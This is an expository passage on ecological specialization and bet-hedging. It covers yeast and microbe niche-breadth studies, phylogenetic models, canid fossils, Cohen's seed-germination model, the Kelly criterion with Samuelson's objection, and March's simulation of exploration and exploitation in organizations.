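Levins's graph helps explain these results. A population that starts well inside the edge of its fitness set can improve in both habitats at once, so an experiment may show no trade-off early on. The trade-off appears only as the population nears the edge, as it did with galactose. For the same reason, a living generalist can outcompete a living specialist that is far from the edge.

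A species that loses an ability doesn't necessarily benefit from the loss. Colles and colleagues distinguish a true trade-off, where a species gives up one ability to improve another, from the slow decay of an ability it no longer uses. For example, mutations that ruin a microbe's ability to digest galactose do no harm if it never encounters galactose, so they can accumulate without making the microbe any better at using fructose.

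The largest comparison of species supports decay more than a trade-off. *Genomic factors shape carbon and nitrogen metabolic niche breadth across Saccharomycotina yeasts* (Opulente, LaBella and colleagues, 2024) measured how fast 853 strains of yeast grew on 18 carbon sources, mostly sugars. It classified 110 strains as specialists, which typically used 4 of the sources, and 95 as generalists, which typically used 12. The rest fell in between.

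Opulente and colleagues counted a growth rate as fast if it was in the top quarter for that source. By this measure, 15% of the specialists' growth rates were fast, compared with 33% of the generalists'. Specialists lagged even on their favourite food. When the researchers counted only each strain's best result, the gap widened to 9% against 43%. No specialist was the fastest yeast on any source. Generalists also had more genes, about 36 more for each extra carbon source they could use, while specialists had repeatedly evolved by losing genes and abilities.

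These results show that a broad diet does not, as a rule, make a yeast grow slowly, but they don't rule out every cost of breadth. Fasanello and colleagues note that researchers can miss a trade-off by measuring the wrong kind of performance. A specialist yeast might survive hunger or heat better than a generalist, which a test of growth on plentiful sugar would not show. Laboratory conditions can also mislead, since a yeast that copes badly with them might grow slowly and fail on many sugars, and so look like a slow specialist.

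*The fitness trade-off between growth and stress resistance determines the phenotypic landscape* (2024) does find a trade-off in yeast. It combines growth measurements from five earlier studies. In most of the data sets, the conditions fall into two groups, and strains that grow well in one group tend to grow badly in the other. But this pattern held only for domesticated strains, not wild ones, so it is a weak objection to a comparison of species that mostly live in the wild.

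Specialists seem to do best in harsh places. In *Niche breadth specialization impacts ecological and evolutionary adaptation following environmental change* (2024), Gubry-Rangin, Aigle and colleagues studied archaea, single-celled organisms that resemble bacteria, in 47 British soils. They defined specialists as types that live in a narrow range of acidity. Generalists were more common in most soils, but specialists were more common in acidic soils (pH 5 or less).

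The team then made some soil with a pH of 6 more acidic and some more alkaline. After 30 days, specialists had grown more than generalists in the acidified soil. Gubry-Rangin and colleagues conclude that generalists cope better with change unless it leads to extreme conditions. The evidence that generalists cope better with change is thin, because they clearly outgrew specialists only in the unchanged soil. The difference in the more alkaline soil was not statistically significant.

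### Three claims about dead ends

Many biologists have thought that specialization is an evolutionary dead end. This can mean that specialists rarely evolve back into generalists, that they split into new species less often, or that they go extinct sooner. Any of these can be true without the others.

For example, suppose specialist species split at a rate of 0.5 per million years and go extinct at a rate of 0.4, while generalists split at a rate of 0.2 and go extinct at a rate of 0.15. A specialist species then lasts 2.5 million years on average, and a generalist species 6.7 million. Yet the number of specialist species grows by about 10% per million years, twice as fast as the number of generalists, because the gap between their splitting and extinction rates is twice as large.

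Biologists test these claims with a phylogeny, a family tree of species usually built from DNA. They label each living species a specialist or a generalist, then estimate whether its ancestors were specialists or generalists. If specialization is a dead end, specialists should appear mostly at the tips of the tree, on short, recent branches, and should rarely be the ancestors of generalists.

In 2007 Wayne Maddison, Peter Midford and Sarah Otto published the binary-state speciation and extinction model (BiSSE), which tests all three claims together. It has six rates: speciation and extinction for specialists, the same two for generalists, and the rates of change from specialist to generalist and back. For any set of rates, the model gives the probability that evolution would produce the tree that biologists observe. A computer then searches for the rates that make this tree most likely.

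The extinction rates are the least reliable because a tree of living species contains no extinct ones. The model has to estimate extinction from an apparent excess of recent branches, which have had little time to die out. A recent increase in speciation can produce much the same pattern.

BiSSE can also indicate a link between a trait and speciation where none exists. The basic method compares a model in which specialists and generalists have different rates with one in which every species has the same rates. In a large tree, both models are usually wrong. Suppose one generalist reaches a new continent and gives rise to 300 species, most of which remain generalists. BiSSE will probably estimate a higher speciation rate for generalists, even though the continent was the cause. The estimate will look precise because there are 300 species, even though they all descend from one chance arrival.

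Such differences between branches are common. *Macroevolutionary Dynamics in Micro-organisms* (2024) estimates that the rate of diversification (speciation minus extinction) shifted about 31 times in one large group of bacteria. The shifts were unrelated to whether the bacteria lived in one kind of environment or several.

A better test includes models in which diversification rates vary for reasons unrelated to the trait. *Evolution of diverse host infection mechanisms delineates an adaptive radiation* does this for freshwater mussels, which use lures to attract the fish that carry their larvae. For one type of lure, a model without a lure effect fitted best. For another, BiSSE fitted best by a small margin, with estimated rates of 11.7 for species with the lure and 8.5 for those without.

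### Conflicting family trees

In about 80% of the phylogenetic studies that Colles and colleagues reviewed, specialists either became generalists again or survived as specialists. One group of butterflies began as specialists and later produced both generalists and specialists on new plants. *Dalechampia*, an African plant with specialized pollinators, came to rely on a more varied set after it reached Madagascar, where its original pollinators were missing. By contrast, bark beetles that feed on a single genus of tree appear only at or near the tips of the beetle phylogeny, as the dead-end idea predicts.

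In *Diversity of Phylogenetic Information According to the Locus and the Taxonomic Level*, Roy, Dowling and colleagues (2010) likewise found that a generalist mite, which feeds on nine orders of birds, evolved its broad diet relatively late. They cite Douglas Futuyma and Gabriel Moreno's argument that specialists are less likely to return to a broad niche once they have lost body parts or other traits. By this argument, a beetle that merely prefers one plant can switch more easily than a yeast that has lost the genes for digesting a sugar.

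The 80% figure may be too favourable to specialists. Every study in which specialists outnumbered generalists concluded that specialization was not a dead end, compared with two-thirds of the other studies. The difference is not quite statistically significant, but it suggests that the mix of species in an evolutionary tree can affect a study's conclusion.

Day, Hua and Bromham (2016) reduced this problem in *Is specialization an evolutionary dead end?* by applying the same measures to ten phylogenies, including some of plants and insects. They compared the results with what they would expect if specialization had no effect. In two cases, plants with specific pollinators and flies with specific hosts, specialists diversified less or did not persist as specialists for as long. In most of the others, the pattern could have been due to chance.

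Findings on microbes conflict even more sharply. Sriswasdi, Yang and Iwasaki (2017), in *Generalist species drive microbial dispersion and evolution*, collected genetic data from 61 environments, including soil, seawater and the human gut, and grouped similar ones into 11 clusters. They called a microbe a specialist if it lived in only one cluster and a generalist if it lived in at least five. Using BiSSE, they estimated that generalists form new species 19 times as fast as specialists. Generalists also turned into specialists three times as often as specialists turned into generalists. Specialists went extinct faster than they formed new species, but generalists did not.

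Sriswasdi and colleagues argue that specialists can remain common even if they go extinct faster than they form new species, because generalists keep evolving into specialists. Suppose there are 100 generalist species and 300 specialist species. Over some period, generalists form 10 more species than they lose to extinction, but 9 generalists become specialists. Specialists lose 6 more species to extinction than they form, but gain the 9 former generalists. There are now 101 generalists and 303 specialists. Both groups have grown by 1%, so specialists are still three times as common as generalists.

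Li, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Ecological and evolutionary processes involved in shaping microbial habitat generalists and specialists*, reached the opposite conclusion with the same type of model. They took 90 samples of moss, soil, sediment, water and tree-hole debris from six parks in Xiamen, China. Among bacteria and archaea, they estimated that specialists had a speciation rate of 47.5 and an extinction rate of 0.9, while generalists had rates of 26.3 and 25.9. Specialists also did better among microbes with more complex cells.

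Li and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to definitions. They combined three measures of niche breadth, some of which account for a microbe's abundance in each habitat, while Sriswasdi and colleagues counted the environments where it occurs. Li and colleagues also suggest that cities may create new niches, but that seems unlikely to explain much, because most of the branching in these trees must be far older than any city. The scale of the survey is a more serious problem, because a microbe found only in the ponds of Xiamen's parks may live in many other habitats elsewhere.

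The mix of species in each analysis may also have affected the estimated speciation rates. Sriswasdi and colleagues identified 12 times as many specialists as generalists, but their tree contained 710 generalists and only 545 specialists, because many of the specialists were not in the reference tree they used. If most specialists are missing, the remaining ones will seem to have split less often than they did. The researchers tested their result by removing species at random, but this doesn't show what happens when one group is missing much more often than the other. In the park study, specialists made up 94% of the bacteria and archaea that Li and colleagues classified as strict specialists or generalists. In both studies, the group with more species in the analysis also had the higher estimated speciation rate.

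Gubry-Rangin and colleagues used the most careful method of the three microbial studies. They fitted 18 models to the family tree of their soil archaea, and in some of the models diversification varied for reasons unrelated to niche breadth. In the best model, specialists and generalists diversified at the same rate, but generalists became specialists six times as often as specialists became generalists. At those rates, there would eventually be about six specialists for each generalist. The sample had about four, though most of these were types that the team had found in only one soil and counted as specialists by default.

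This result concerns only acidity, so it doesn't directly refute a study of microbes that live in many environments. But it does show that allowing for other causes in a model can change the conclusion. The 19-fold difference is poor evidence for a general rule until someone repeats the analysis with such models and a more complete tree.

The studies agree more about the direction of change. Grismer, Wood and colleagues (2020), in *Evolution of habitat preference in 243 species of Bent‐toed geckos*, found that geckos with general habitats gave rise to specialists about four times as often as the reverse. The largest groups of related species live in rocky places, and about 30% of all the species live only around limestone. These geckos seldom return to a general habitat, but they have split into many new species, so specialization has not been a dead end for them.

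### What fossils add

Fossils provide direct evidence of extinction. Colles and colleagues' review included 16 fossil studies of how long species or larger groups lasted, and 10 found that specialists lasted for less time. Four of six studies of major extinctions found that specialists were less likely to survive. For example, when an asteroid impact ended the age of dinosaurs, sea urchins with mixed diets survived better than those that ate only plants. Eight of ten studies of diet found that specialists did worse, but the studies of habitat were evenly split.

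Palaeontologists often have to infer an animal's diet from its shape, and studies that did so were more likely to find that specialists were short-lived than studies with direct evidence of diet or habitat. Most research on living species finds that specialists are declining, but a rare species can look like a specialist because few people have seen it. Colles and colleagues therefore recalculated the results without studies that had these or other known biases. Specialists did worse in 73% of the remaining studies of living species, 45% of the fossil studies and 43% of the phylogenetic studies.

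Part of the remaining difference may come from why a species specializes. Colles and colleagues point out that some animals eat one food because their bodies can't handle anything else, while others have time to search for the food they like best. An animal with little time to search eats whatever it finds, so it looks like a generalist. A choosy animal can change its diet if its favourite food disappears. Many phylogenetic studies look at insects and their host plants, and choosiness may be common among these insects. Fossil studies often identify specialists by teeth or other body parts that limited what they could eat.

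North American dogs have one of the best fossil records for testing this. In *Dietary specialization is linked to reduced species durations* (2018), Balisi, Casey and Van Valkenburgh used teeth and jaws to estimate how much meat was in the diets of extinct species from the past 40 million years. The species that lasted longest, up to about 13 million years, had mixed diets. Species that ate mostly meat or mostly other foods tended to disappear sooner.

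The statistical support is modest. Meat-eating had no straight-line relationship with how long a species lasted, which is to be expected if both extremes are risky. When Balisi and colleagues analysed the two sides separately, the link was significant only for the meat-eaters, and only after they left out three highly carnivorous species that lasted 6 to 9 million years. Few fossils of the least carnivorous species were complete enough to measure.

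In *Iterative evolution of large-bodied hypercarnivory in canids benefits species but not clades*, Balisi and Van Valkenburgh (2020) then focused on large hypercarnivores, dogs of about 20 kilograms or more whose diet was over 70% meat. They compared the species that survived with those that died out at 17 points in time. Large hypercarnivores were significantly more likely than other dogs to die out at only one of these points, the last, about 11,000 years ago, when North America lost the dire wolf and two other species. For most of their history, their extinction rate was similar to that of other dogs.

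The groups that large hypercarnivores belonged to did not do as well. The dog family has three subfamilies, and each began with small animals that ate a mixed diet and later produced large hypercarnivores. Two of the three are now extinct. Balisi and Van Valkenburgh conclude that being large and hypercarnivorous harmed clades (an ancestor and all its descendants) but not individual species.

Evolution towards eating meat is hard to reverse because it reduces the parts of the teeth that grind plants, and lost structures rarely evolve again. If each lineage can evolve only towards eating more meat, specialists will become more common as a clade ages, so they will be common when it goes extinct, whatever the cause. Balisi and Van Valkenburgh acknowledge this, and two extinct subfamilies are too few to show whether specialization contributed to extinction.

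Their finding about species also seems to conflict with the 2018 study, since species that last for less time must have a higher extinction rate. One reason may be that the comparison group, "all other dogs", included small species at the opposite extreme of diet, which also tended to be short-lived. This would hide some of the large hypercarnivores' disadvantage.

Sabre-toothed cats had higher extinction rates than other cats. Balisi and Van Valkenburgh suggest that this is because sabre-tooths had lost nearly all their ability to chew and grind, while even the most carnivorous dogs kept simplified back teeth. Hunting in packs may also have let dogs take a wider range of prey.

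### How a winning trait can shorten a lineage's life

Natural selection within a species depends on which individuals leave more offspring now. Suppose dogs with sharper, narrower teeth leave 1% more offspring than their rivals, and one dog in a million has such teeth at first. Half the population will have them after about 1,400 generations. That is 7,000 years at five years per generation, while the typical dog species in the 2018 study lasted 3.7 million years.

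Even if the new teeth halve the time the species will survive, it dies out long after the dogs with the old teeth have gone. Dogs with the new teeth left more offspring than dogs with the old teeth, and no dog gained anything from the species' later survival. Lineages that kept their broader diet are still more likely to be alive millions of years later, but new specialists can evolve faster than old ones die out.

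Selection within a species can preserve a broad diet only if bad times return before specialists have replaced all the generalists. A famine every 50 years would repeatedly favour dogs that could also eat plants. If a famine came only once in 100,000 years, those dogs might die out before it arrived.

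## How should resources be divided when the environment cannot be predicted?

Desert annuals face bad years much more often than dogs faced famines. An annual plant lives for a single season, and in many years too little rain falls for it to produce seeds. If all of a plant's seeds sprouted in the same dry spring, its line would end, so many desert species keep some seeds dormant in the soil. The best share of seeds to keep dormant depends on how population growth compounds over many years.

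### Growth that multiplies

Suppose a population grows by 30% in good years and shrinks by 20% in bad years, and the two alternate. The yearly changes average 5% growth, but over two years the population grows by a factor of 1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04, or about 2% a year.

The correct figure is the geometric mean, which for *n* years is the *n*th root of the product of the yearly growth factors. It is lower than the ordinary average (the arithmetic mean) unless every year is the same, and more variation usually widens the gap. When the factors are close to 1, the geometric mean is roughly the arithmetic mean minus half the variance.

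When returns multiply, a single zero makes the whole product zero. An investor who doubles their money ten times and then loses all of it has nothing left to invest. A worker who earns nothing one day loses only that day's wages, because wages add up.

### The seed problem

Cohen (1966), in *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment*, modelled an annual plant whose seeds either germinate or stay dormant. Suppose good and bad years are equally likely. A seed that germinates yields 4 seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, and dormant seeds always survive. If a fraction *G* of the seeds germinates each year, the number of seeds changes by a factor of

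1 − *G* + 4*G* = 1 + 3*G* in a good year, and 1 − *G* in a bad year.

Over many years, about half will be good, so the yearly growth factor is the square root of (1 + 3*G*)(1 − *G*). This is highest when *G* is one third.

| Share that germinates | Good year | Bad year | Arithmetic mean | Long-run growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | × 1 | × 1 | 1.00 | 0% |
| One third | × 2 | × 0.67 | 1.33 | 15% |
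| One half | × 2.5 | × 0.5 | 1.50 | 12% |
| Two thirds | × 3 | × 0.33 | 1.67 | 0% |
| All | × 4 | × 0 | 2.00 | Extinction |

The arithmetic mean rises with each row of the table. A plant whose seeds all germinate averages 1,024 descendants per seed after ten years, but only because it has a 1-in-1,024 chance of ten good years in a row, which would leave about a million descendants per seed. In every other case it has no descendants.

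This happens because every seed gets the same weather. If each seed landed in a patch with its own weather, half of them would succeed every year, and a large population would double each year by germinating all its seeds. Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2010) likewise stress in *The fitness value of information* that long-run growth matters most when conditions change between generations and affect everyone the same way.

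Biologists call it bet-hedging when a lineage accepts lower average success in exchange for less variation between good and bad periods. This trade isn't always worthwhile. If a seed that germinated in a bad year still left 0.6 seeds on average, the plant would do best if all its seeds germinated, because a bad year would no longer be disastrous.

Dormant seeds can die. If a fifth of them died each year, the best share to germinate would rise to three eighths, and the population would only just hold steady. Higher yields also raise the best share, but there is a limit. Rees (1994) notes Cohen's result that when plants produce very many seeds, the best share is about equal to the chance of a good year. With a yield of 100 instead of 4, it would be 49.5%.

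### The Kelly criterion

A gambler who reinvests their winnings has the same problem as the plant. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) asked how much of their money such a gambler should stake on each of a long series of favourable bets.

Suppose the gambler wins 60% of the time at even money, meaning that a win pays as much as the stake. If they stake a fraction *f* of their money each time, a win multiplies it by 1 + *f* and a loss by 1 − *f*. The logarithm of their money therefore grows on average by

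0.6 log(1 + *f*) + 0.4 log(1 − *f*)

per bet. At the maximum, 0.6/(1 + *f*) equals 0.4/(1 − *f*), which gives *f* = 0.2. For even-money bets, the Kelly criterion is to stake the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. Here the gambler's money grows by about 2% per bet.

A stake of 10% still gives growth of 1.5%. With a stake of 40%, the gambler slowly loses money, even though each bet gains 8% on average. Staking everything gives the highest average, 6.2 times the starting sum after ten bets, but the gambler has a 99.4% chance of being broke by then.

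For other odds, *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections* (Ziemba, 2016) states the rule as the edge divided by the odds. The edge is the average gain per dollar staked, and the odds are the profit per dollar if the bet wins. A germinating seed is a bet with an edge of 1 and odds of 3 to 1, so the rule again gives one third.

Overconfidence is expensive under this rule. A gambler who thinks the 60% bet is a 70% bet will stake 40% and lose money in the long run on a favourable game, while one who thinks it is a 50% bet will stake nothing and keep what they have. *Adaptive strategy in Kelly's horse races model* (2022) studies gamblers who learn the probabilities as they play, and so end up with less capital than a fully informed gambler would. It also notes that most gamblers stake only a fraction of what Kelly's rule recommends, accepting slower growth for less risk.

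Kelly's rule applies only if gamblers can reinvest their winnings. Kelly gives the example of someone who may bet one dollar a week but may not add their winnings to later bets. Those winnings add up instead of multiplying, so this gambler should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest average return.

### What a forecast is worth

If a plant could tell which years would be good, it could germinate all its seeds in those years and none in the others. In the seed problem, its population would then quadruple in good years and hold steady in bad ones, growing by an average of 100% a year instead of 15%.

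Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues worked out what such knowledge is worth in a simpler case, where organisms can develop into either of two types. The first type leaves 7 offspring in a wet year and none in a dry one, and the second leaves 3.5 in a dry year and none in a wet one. If a fraction *x* of the organisms become the first type, the population grows by a factor of 7*x* in wet years and 3.5(1 − *x*) in dry years.

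The best *x* is the chance of a wet year. The values 7 and 3.5 do not affect it, because they multiply the population by the same amount whatever *x* is. This is called proportional betting. Kelly found the same rule for gamblers who divide all their money among the possible outcomes of a race. If the track takes no cut, they should bet on each outcome in proportion to its true probability and ignore the odds.

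If wet and dry years are equally likely, proportional betting gives a yearly growth factor of 2.47. With perfect forecasts, it would be 4.95, which is twice as high. The difference depends on the entropy of the environment, a measure of uncertainty:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where the sum runs over the possible kinds of year and *p* is the probability of each. Two equally likely kinds of year have an entropy of 1 bit, and each bit of uncertainty halves the growth factor. If 90% of years were wet, the entropy would be 0.47 bits, and perfect forecasts would raise the growth factor by only 38%.

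An imperfect forecast reduces uncertainty about the environment by an amount equal to the mutual information between the two. If both kinds of year are equally likely, a forecast that is right 80% of the time removes 0.28 bits of uncertainty and raises the growth factor by 21%.

The same calculation explains the gambler's 2%. Kelly imagined someone who receives tips about games between evenly matched teams and can still bet at even money. If the tips are always right, they provide 1 bit each, and the gambler can double their money every time. If the tips are right 60% of the time, they provide 0.029 bits each, which allows growth of 2% per bet.

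Information is often worth less than this when a wrong choice isn't fatal. In another example from Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues, the first type leaves 5 offspring in wet years and 1 in dry years, while the second leaves 1 in wet years and 3 in dry years. The population should hedge only if the chance of a wet year is between 1/7 and 5/7. At even chances, 62.5% should become the first type, and perfect forecasts would raise the growth factor by 56% instead of doubling it. They proved that a forecast can never be worth more than the mutual information between it and the environment. It can be worth nothing, for example if the chance of a wet year is above 5/7 whatever the forecast, because all the organisms would become the first type anyway.

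### A cautious generalist or a portfolio of specialists?

A lineage can hedge in two ways. According to *Bet-hedging in innate and adaptive immune systems*, every individual in conservative bet-hedging is of a type that does tolerably in most conditions but is rarely the best. In diversified bet-hedging, individuals differ, so that whatever happens, some are suited to it. Cohen's seeds are a diversified hedge, since some germinate and others wait.

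The choice between a generalist and a mix of specialists depends partly on how good the generalist is. Suppose wet-year and dry-year specialists each score 10 in their own kind of year and nothing in the other. A population split evenly between them averages 5 every year. A generalist that scores 6 every year is better than this split, but one that scores 4 is worse. *Phenotypic diversity as an adaptation to environmental uncertainty* (Donaldson-Matasci, Lachmann and Bergstrom) extends Levins's fitness sets to find the best amount of diversity in such cases.

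The best hedge may also combine the two. The table gives the long-run growth factor when the generalist scores 6.

| Chance of a wet year | All generalists | Best split between the two specialists | Best mix of all three types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 (all generalists) |
| 70% | 6.0 | 5.4 | 6.1 (25% wet-year specialists, the rest generalists) |
| 90% | 6.0 | 7.2 | 7.5 (75% wet-year specialists, the rest generalists) |

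The workshop choosing one machine for one season should switch entirely to the specialized machine once the chance of task A passes 60%. The lineage should start adding specialists at the same point but keep some generalists until dry years stop altogether. Mafessoni (2021) also finds that the two kinds of hedging occur together when there are more kinds of environment than types the organism can develop into.

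*Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations* uses "bet-hedging" only for strategies that lower an individual's expected success, so playing it safe doesn't always qualify. When wet and dry years are equally likely, the generalist in the table scores more on average than a specialist, so it isn't bet-hedging. When 70% of years are wet, a wet-year specialist averages 7 and the generalist 6, so the generalist does give up expected success.

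Generalists have another advantage if each individual must live through several kinds of conditions. Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen (2020), in *Generalists versus specialists in fluctuating environments*, distinguish gains that add up over a lifetime, such as food, from gains that multiply, such as chances of survival. Suppose a specialist has a 90% chance of surviving one season and a 30% chance of surviving the other, while a generalist has a 60% chance in each. The generalist survives both seasons 36% of the time and the specialist only 27%. Mixing specialists in different seasons doesn't help, because each individual still has to survive both. If the same numbers were amounts of food, the generalist and the specialist would eat the same total.

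A portfolio also requires enough separate units to divide. A species with millions of seeds can hold a third of them back, but a workshop that can afford only one machine has to choose one kind.

### Do plants and bacteria hedge?

Desert plants provide some of the best evidence from the wild. The ecologists Jennifer Gremer and Lawrence Venable, with colleagues, used long-term records of 12 species of winter annuals in the Sonoran Desert to calculate what share of their seeds should germinate. The predictions matched the plants' actual germination well. This is stronger evidence than the existence of dormant seeds alone, because the theory predicts how many should stay dormant.

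The plants also seemed to time their germination partly by cues about the coming season, but the cues were imperfect, so the plants still gained from hedging. *Weather the storm by spreading your investments* (Ortiz-Ross, 2025) describes newer work by Gremer, Venable and others on how changing rainfall affects the best strategy.

Variation alone doesn't show that a species is hedging. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues point out that it is often hard to tell whether organisms vary at random or respond to cues that researchers haven't noticed. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* (2020) still describes clear cases of hedging in the wild as elusive.

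Paul Rainey, Hubertus Beaumont and colleagues watched bet-hedging evolve in the laboratory, as they describe in *The evolutionary emergence of stochastic phenotype switching in bacteria* (2011). They grew 12 lines of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* alternately in still and shaken broth. After three days in each, they spread the bacteria on plates and looked at the colonies. They discarded the type that had started the round and began the next round with a single colony of a new type. The procedure imitated an immune system that learns to recognize the most common form of a microbe and destroys it.

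At first, each line survived through new mutations. In the ninth round, two of the 12 lines produced bacteria that switched at random between two forms, one with a thick capsule around the cell and one mostly without. A colony of either form soon produced both, so these bacteria no longer needed a new mutation to survive each round. One of the switching types had gained nine mutations, and the last was enough to cause switching even in the original strain.

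The experiment shows that natural selection can produce bet-hedging from scratch, but its conditions were very favourable. The researchers always removed the common type, so being different was enough to survive. Starting each round from one colony also removed much of the usual disadvantage of producing badly adapted offspring. In later simulations, Eric Libby and Rainey found that switching could still spread under less strict rules.

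Some bacteria hedge by keeping a very small share of their population dormant. According to *Environmental fluctuations and their effects on microbial communities, populations and individuals*, about one cell in a million in a fast-growing population of *E. coli* stops growing. These cells can survive an antibiotic that kills the others and then restart the population. The new population has the same small share of dormant cells, so the survivors were protected by dormancy rather than inherited resistance.

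### Samuelson's objection

Natural selection favours lineages that grow, but a person may want something other than the fastest growth. The economist Paul Samuelson made this objection to Kelly's rule in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971). He accepted that a gambler who maximizes the geometric mean is "virtually certain" to end up richer than one who follows a different rule, if they play for long enough, but he argued that this doesn't mean everyone should maximize it.

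Economists use a utility function to describe how much a person values each amount of wealth. A rational gambler chooses the stake with the highest expected utility. For the 60% bet, several common utility functions lead to very different stakes.

| Utility of wealth *w* | Best stake | Long-run growth per bet |
|---|---|---|
| *w* (linear) | 100% | Ruin |
| √*w* | 38% | 0.1% |
| log *w* | 20% | 2.0% |
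| −1/*w* | 10% | 1.5% |

Kelly's rule is best only for logarithmic utility, in which each doubling of wealth adds the same utility. The best stakes for the other utility functions also don't depend on how many bets remain. After 100 bets, a gambler with square-root utility has about 60% more expected utility from staking 38% than from staking 20%, and the gap keeps growing with more bets. Staking 38% usually leaves this gambler with less money, but the rare large fortunes add enough utility to make up for it.

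In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979), Samuelson again granted that the growth maximizer will very probably end up with more wealth, but denied that this is a reason to change one's tastes for risk.

Kelly had anticipated part of the objection. He wrote in 1956 that the logarithm appears because the logarithms of repeated gains and losses add up, so their average becomes predictable over many bets, and that it has nothing to do with how the gambler values money. He also admitted that if the game ends after a fixed number of bets, the best stake depends on how the gambler values being rich or broke.

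Ziemba, a defender of the rule, agrees that Samuelson's points are theoretically correct. He quotes the economist Harry Markowitz, who replied that it is still reasonable to say the growth-maximizing portfolio does better in the long run, because after some point it stays ahead forever. Markowitz added that this doesn't mean an investor with a finite life must choose it. *Kelly isn’t (just) about logarithmic utility* lists other properties that don't depend on the utility function. For example, no other strategy has more than an even chance of beating Kelly's.

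Kelly's defenders and Samuelson hardly disagree about the mathematics. The defenders describe what will almost certainly happen, while Samuelson asks whether a particular person should prefer that outcome to a small chance of something much better. He is right that the number of bets can't settle that question. Kelly's rule is still a good choice for people who care mainly about the typical outcome.

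The growth-maximizing strategy can also take a great many bets to pull ahead when risks are high, according to *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance*. Ziemba reports a simulation in which 1,000 gamblers each made 700 bets with an average gain of 14% on the amount staked. Those who followed Kelly's rule typically finished with 17 times their starting money, but 13% failed to finish ahead, and the unluckiest lost 98%. Staking half as much reduced the typical result to 8 times and the share who failed to finish ahead to under 5%.

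Caution makes sense for small plant populations for a similar reason. In the seed problem, five bad years in a row would reduce ten seeds to about one, even at the best germination rate. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* therefore adds the risk of extinction and a limited time horizon to the usual models.

### When staking everything is rational

An agent whose utility is linear in resources values a second million as much as the first. *Kelly Criteria and Two Envelopes* notes that such an agent may have no reason to follow Kelly's rule. By its own standard, it should stake everything on the 60% bet every time, although it will almost certainly lose everything. The few cases in which it keeps winning are valuable enough to outweigh all the others.

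This reasoning assumes that the agent's wealth can keep doubling. After 40 wins, $100 would become about $110 trillion, close to what the world economy produces in a year, and nobody could accept the next bet. Suppose the agent can never have more than 1,024 times its starting wealth. If it stakes everything each time, it has a 0.6% chance of reaching this limit in ten bets. If it stakes 20% each time, it will almost certainly get there eventually, typically after about 340 bets. With such a limit, even an agent with linear utility should bet cautiously if it has enough time.

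Delay can reverse this conclusion. If each bet took a year and the agent's discount factor were 0.97, a fortune of 1,024 that arrived after 340 years would be worth about 0.03 today. Staking everything for ten years would be worth 4.6.

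## Why do successful organizations get stuck in what they do well?

The gambler who stakes 20% on each bet knows the odds, but an organization usually doesn't know how good its options are. Often it can only find out by trying them, and the time and money it spends doing so can't also go into what already works.

*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) describes organizations as choosing between exploration, which is trying uncertain alternatives through search, experiment and risk-taking, and exploitation, which is using and refining what already works. An organization that only explores collects half-developed ideas and never becomes good at any of them, while one that only exploits may settle on a method that is worse than others it never tried.

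March argued that organizations tend to drift towards exploitation because its results come sooner and are more certain. A company that improves an existing product can see the effect in this year's sales, while basic research may take a decade to earn any money and may never do so.

Success can speed up this drift. Some theories March discusses assume that organizations look for new methods mainly when results fall below target. If so, a company that meets its targets has little reason to look, and by the time it misses them, it may no longer have the money for a long experiment.

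### An organization that learns from its members

March used a simulation to show how an organization can stop learning too early. The simulated world has 30 features, each randomly set to 1 or −1. The organization has 50 members and a code, which stands for its official beliefs and procedures. Each member starts with a random belief of 1, −1 or 0 about each feature, where 0 means no opinion. The code starts with 0 for every feature.

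Each period has two steps:

1. Members learn from the code. Wherever the code contains an opinion that differs from a member's, the member adopts it with probability *p*₁.
2. The organization updates the code, using only the members whose beliefs are more accurate overall than the code. If most of them disagree with the code about a feature, the code changes to their view with probability 1 − (1 − *p*₂)^*k*. Here *k* is the number of these members who disagree with the code minus the number who agree.

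For example, if *p*₂ is 0.5, and six of the better-informed members disagree with the code while four agree, then *k* is 2 and the code has a 75% chance of changing.

Members in the simulation don't observe the world directly. They learn only from the code, which improves only through members who disagree with it. Eventually everyone holds the same beliefs, some of them false, and learning stops.

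The organization ended up with the most knowledge when the code changed quickly but the members learned slowly. Members who learn quickly gain at first, because the code is usually more accurate than the average member. But they may give up a correct belief before it reaches the code. Suppose the code is wrong about a feature and only three members are right. The chance that all three will have adopted the error after one period is 73% if *p*₁ is 0.9, but only 0.1% if *p*₁ is 0.1.

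A group of fast and slow learners did better than a group in which everyone learned at the mixed group's average rate. The slow learners supplied most of the new knowledge, but the fast learners benefited more from it. Members therefore have no personal incentive to learn slowly, even though the organization needs some who do.

New recruits can also preserve disagreement. In the simulation, they know less than the people they replace, but their knowledge is less likely to duplicate what the code already contains. When members learned quickly, moderate staff turnover improved the code.

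Turnover mattered even more when the world changed. March gave each feature a 2% chance of flipping in each period. Without turnover, the members and the code came to agree and stopped changing, and their beliefs eventually became no better than chance. When 10% of the members left each period, the code stayed moderately accurate.

An AI system that everyone in an organization consults could have a similar effect to a high *p*₁. If people adopt its answers quickly, they may lose useful disagreements before anyone has tested them. It could have the opposite effect if it suggests ideas that no one in the organization would have considered.

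March's simulation assumes that the organization can tell which members are better informed, even though nobody can see the world directly. Real organizations may find this much harder.

### The competency trap

Practice can make an inferior method work better than a superior one that an organization hasn't yet mastered. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, call this a competency trap. The effect of practice is often large. In aircraft production, researchers found that the labour cost of the *n*th airframe was roughly the cost of the first one multiplied by *n*^(−*a*), where *a* is a constant. If *a* is 0.32, the cost falls by about 20% each time total output doubles. A manufacturer that switches to a better design may have to start this learning again.

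Suppose an old method yields 5 per period. A new one yields 2 per period for the first three, while people learn it, and 8 after that.

| Periods of use | Total from the old method | Total from the new method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 15 | 6 |
| 6 | 30 | 30 |
| 10 | 50 | 62 |

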